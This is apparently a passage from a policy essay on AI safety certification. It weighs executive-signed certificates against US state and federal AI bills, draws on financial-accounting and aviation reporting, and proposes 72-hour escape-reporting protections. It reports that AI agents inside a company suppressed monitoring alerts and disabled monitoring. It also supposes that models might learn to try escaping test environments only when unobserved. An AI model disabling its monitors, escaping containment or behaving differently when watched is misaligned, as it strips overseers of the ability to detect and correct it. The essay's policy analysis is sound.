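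The FRONTIER Act would override the main disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Senate negotiators have worked on a separate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's proposed *SB3444*, a developer would certify to the attorney general only that it had entered into a particular kind of agreement, a fact anyone can check.

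#### What an executive could honestly sign

The most common objection to safety certificates is that nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do. How serious this objection is depends on what the signer promises.

| Promise | Can the executive know that it is true? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model will not cause a catastrophe | No | Honest executives would refuse to sign |
| The company ran the tests it describes and has disclosed every serious failure | Yes, by asking the staff who ran them | The tests may miss dangerous behaviour |
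| The company's monitoring and other safeguards work | Partly, if staff test them often | A safeguard may fail between tests |

The CEO and CFO face a similar problem with accounts, which depend on estimates, so they vouch only for what they know and for their controls. A safety certificate built on the second and third promises would have the same limits. The third promise, about controls, would be harder to sign because AI agents may be able to interfere with those controls. Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

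Such a certificate would give the authorities a named person to question. It would probably lead executives to collect sub-certifications from the engineers who ran the tests. If OpenAI's executives had been required to certify their monitoring in June 2026, someone would have had to ask whether that monitoring could detect an escape. The answer might have been confident and wrong, but investigators would at least know who gave it.

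The record of certificates on financial accounts is one reason for doubt. Prosecutors and the SEC rarely rely on the certificates alone, and researchers have not been able to isolate their effect on reporting. Safety is also harder to certify because it lacks the detailed, widely accepted rules that accountants use. If experts can disagree about whether a test result is alarming, prosecutors will struggle to prove that an executive knew a reassuring summary was false.

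A certificate that covers only what the signer knows could also discourage people from looking for problems, since a developer that runs fewer tests has fewer failures to disclose. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) raises a similar concern about requiring developers to report every escape from a test environment. Developers could reduce the number of reports by training models not to try to escape, or by training them, perhaps unintentionally, to try only when nobody is watching, and the two would look the same from outside.

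The Canary Institute points to aviation, where people who promptly report a near miss usually avoid discipline, so that fear does not stop them from reporting problems. Legislators could combine that protection with a signed certificate that no AI system has escaped. An executive who reported an escape within 72 hours would face no personal penalty for the escape itself, but one who knew about an escape and certified that none had happened could face prosecution.
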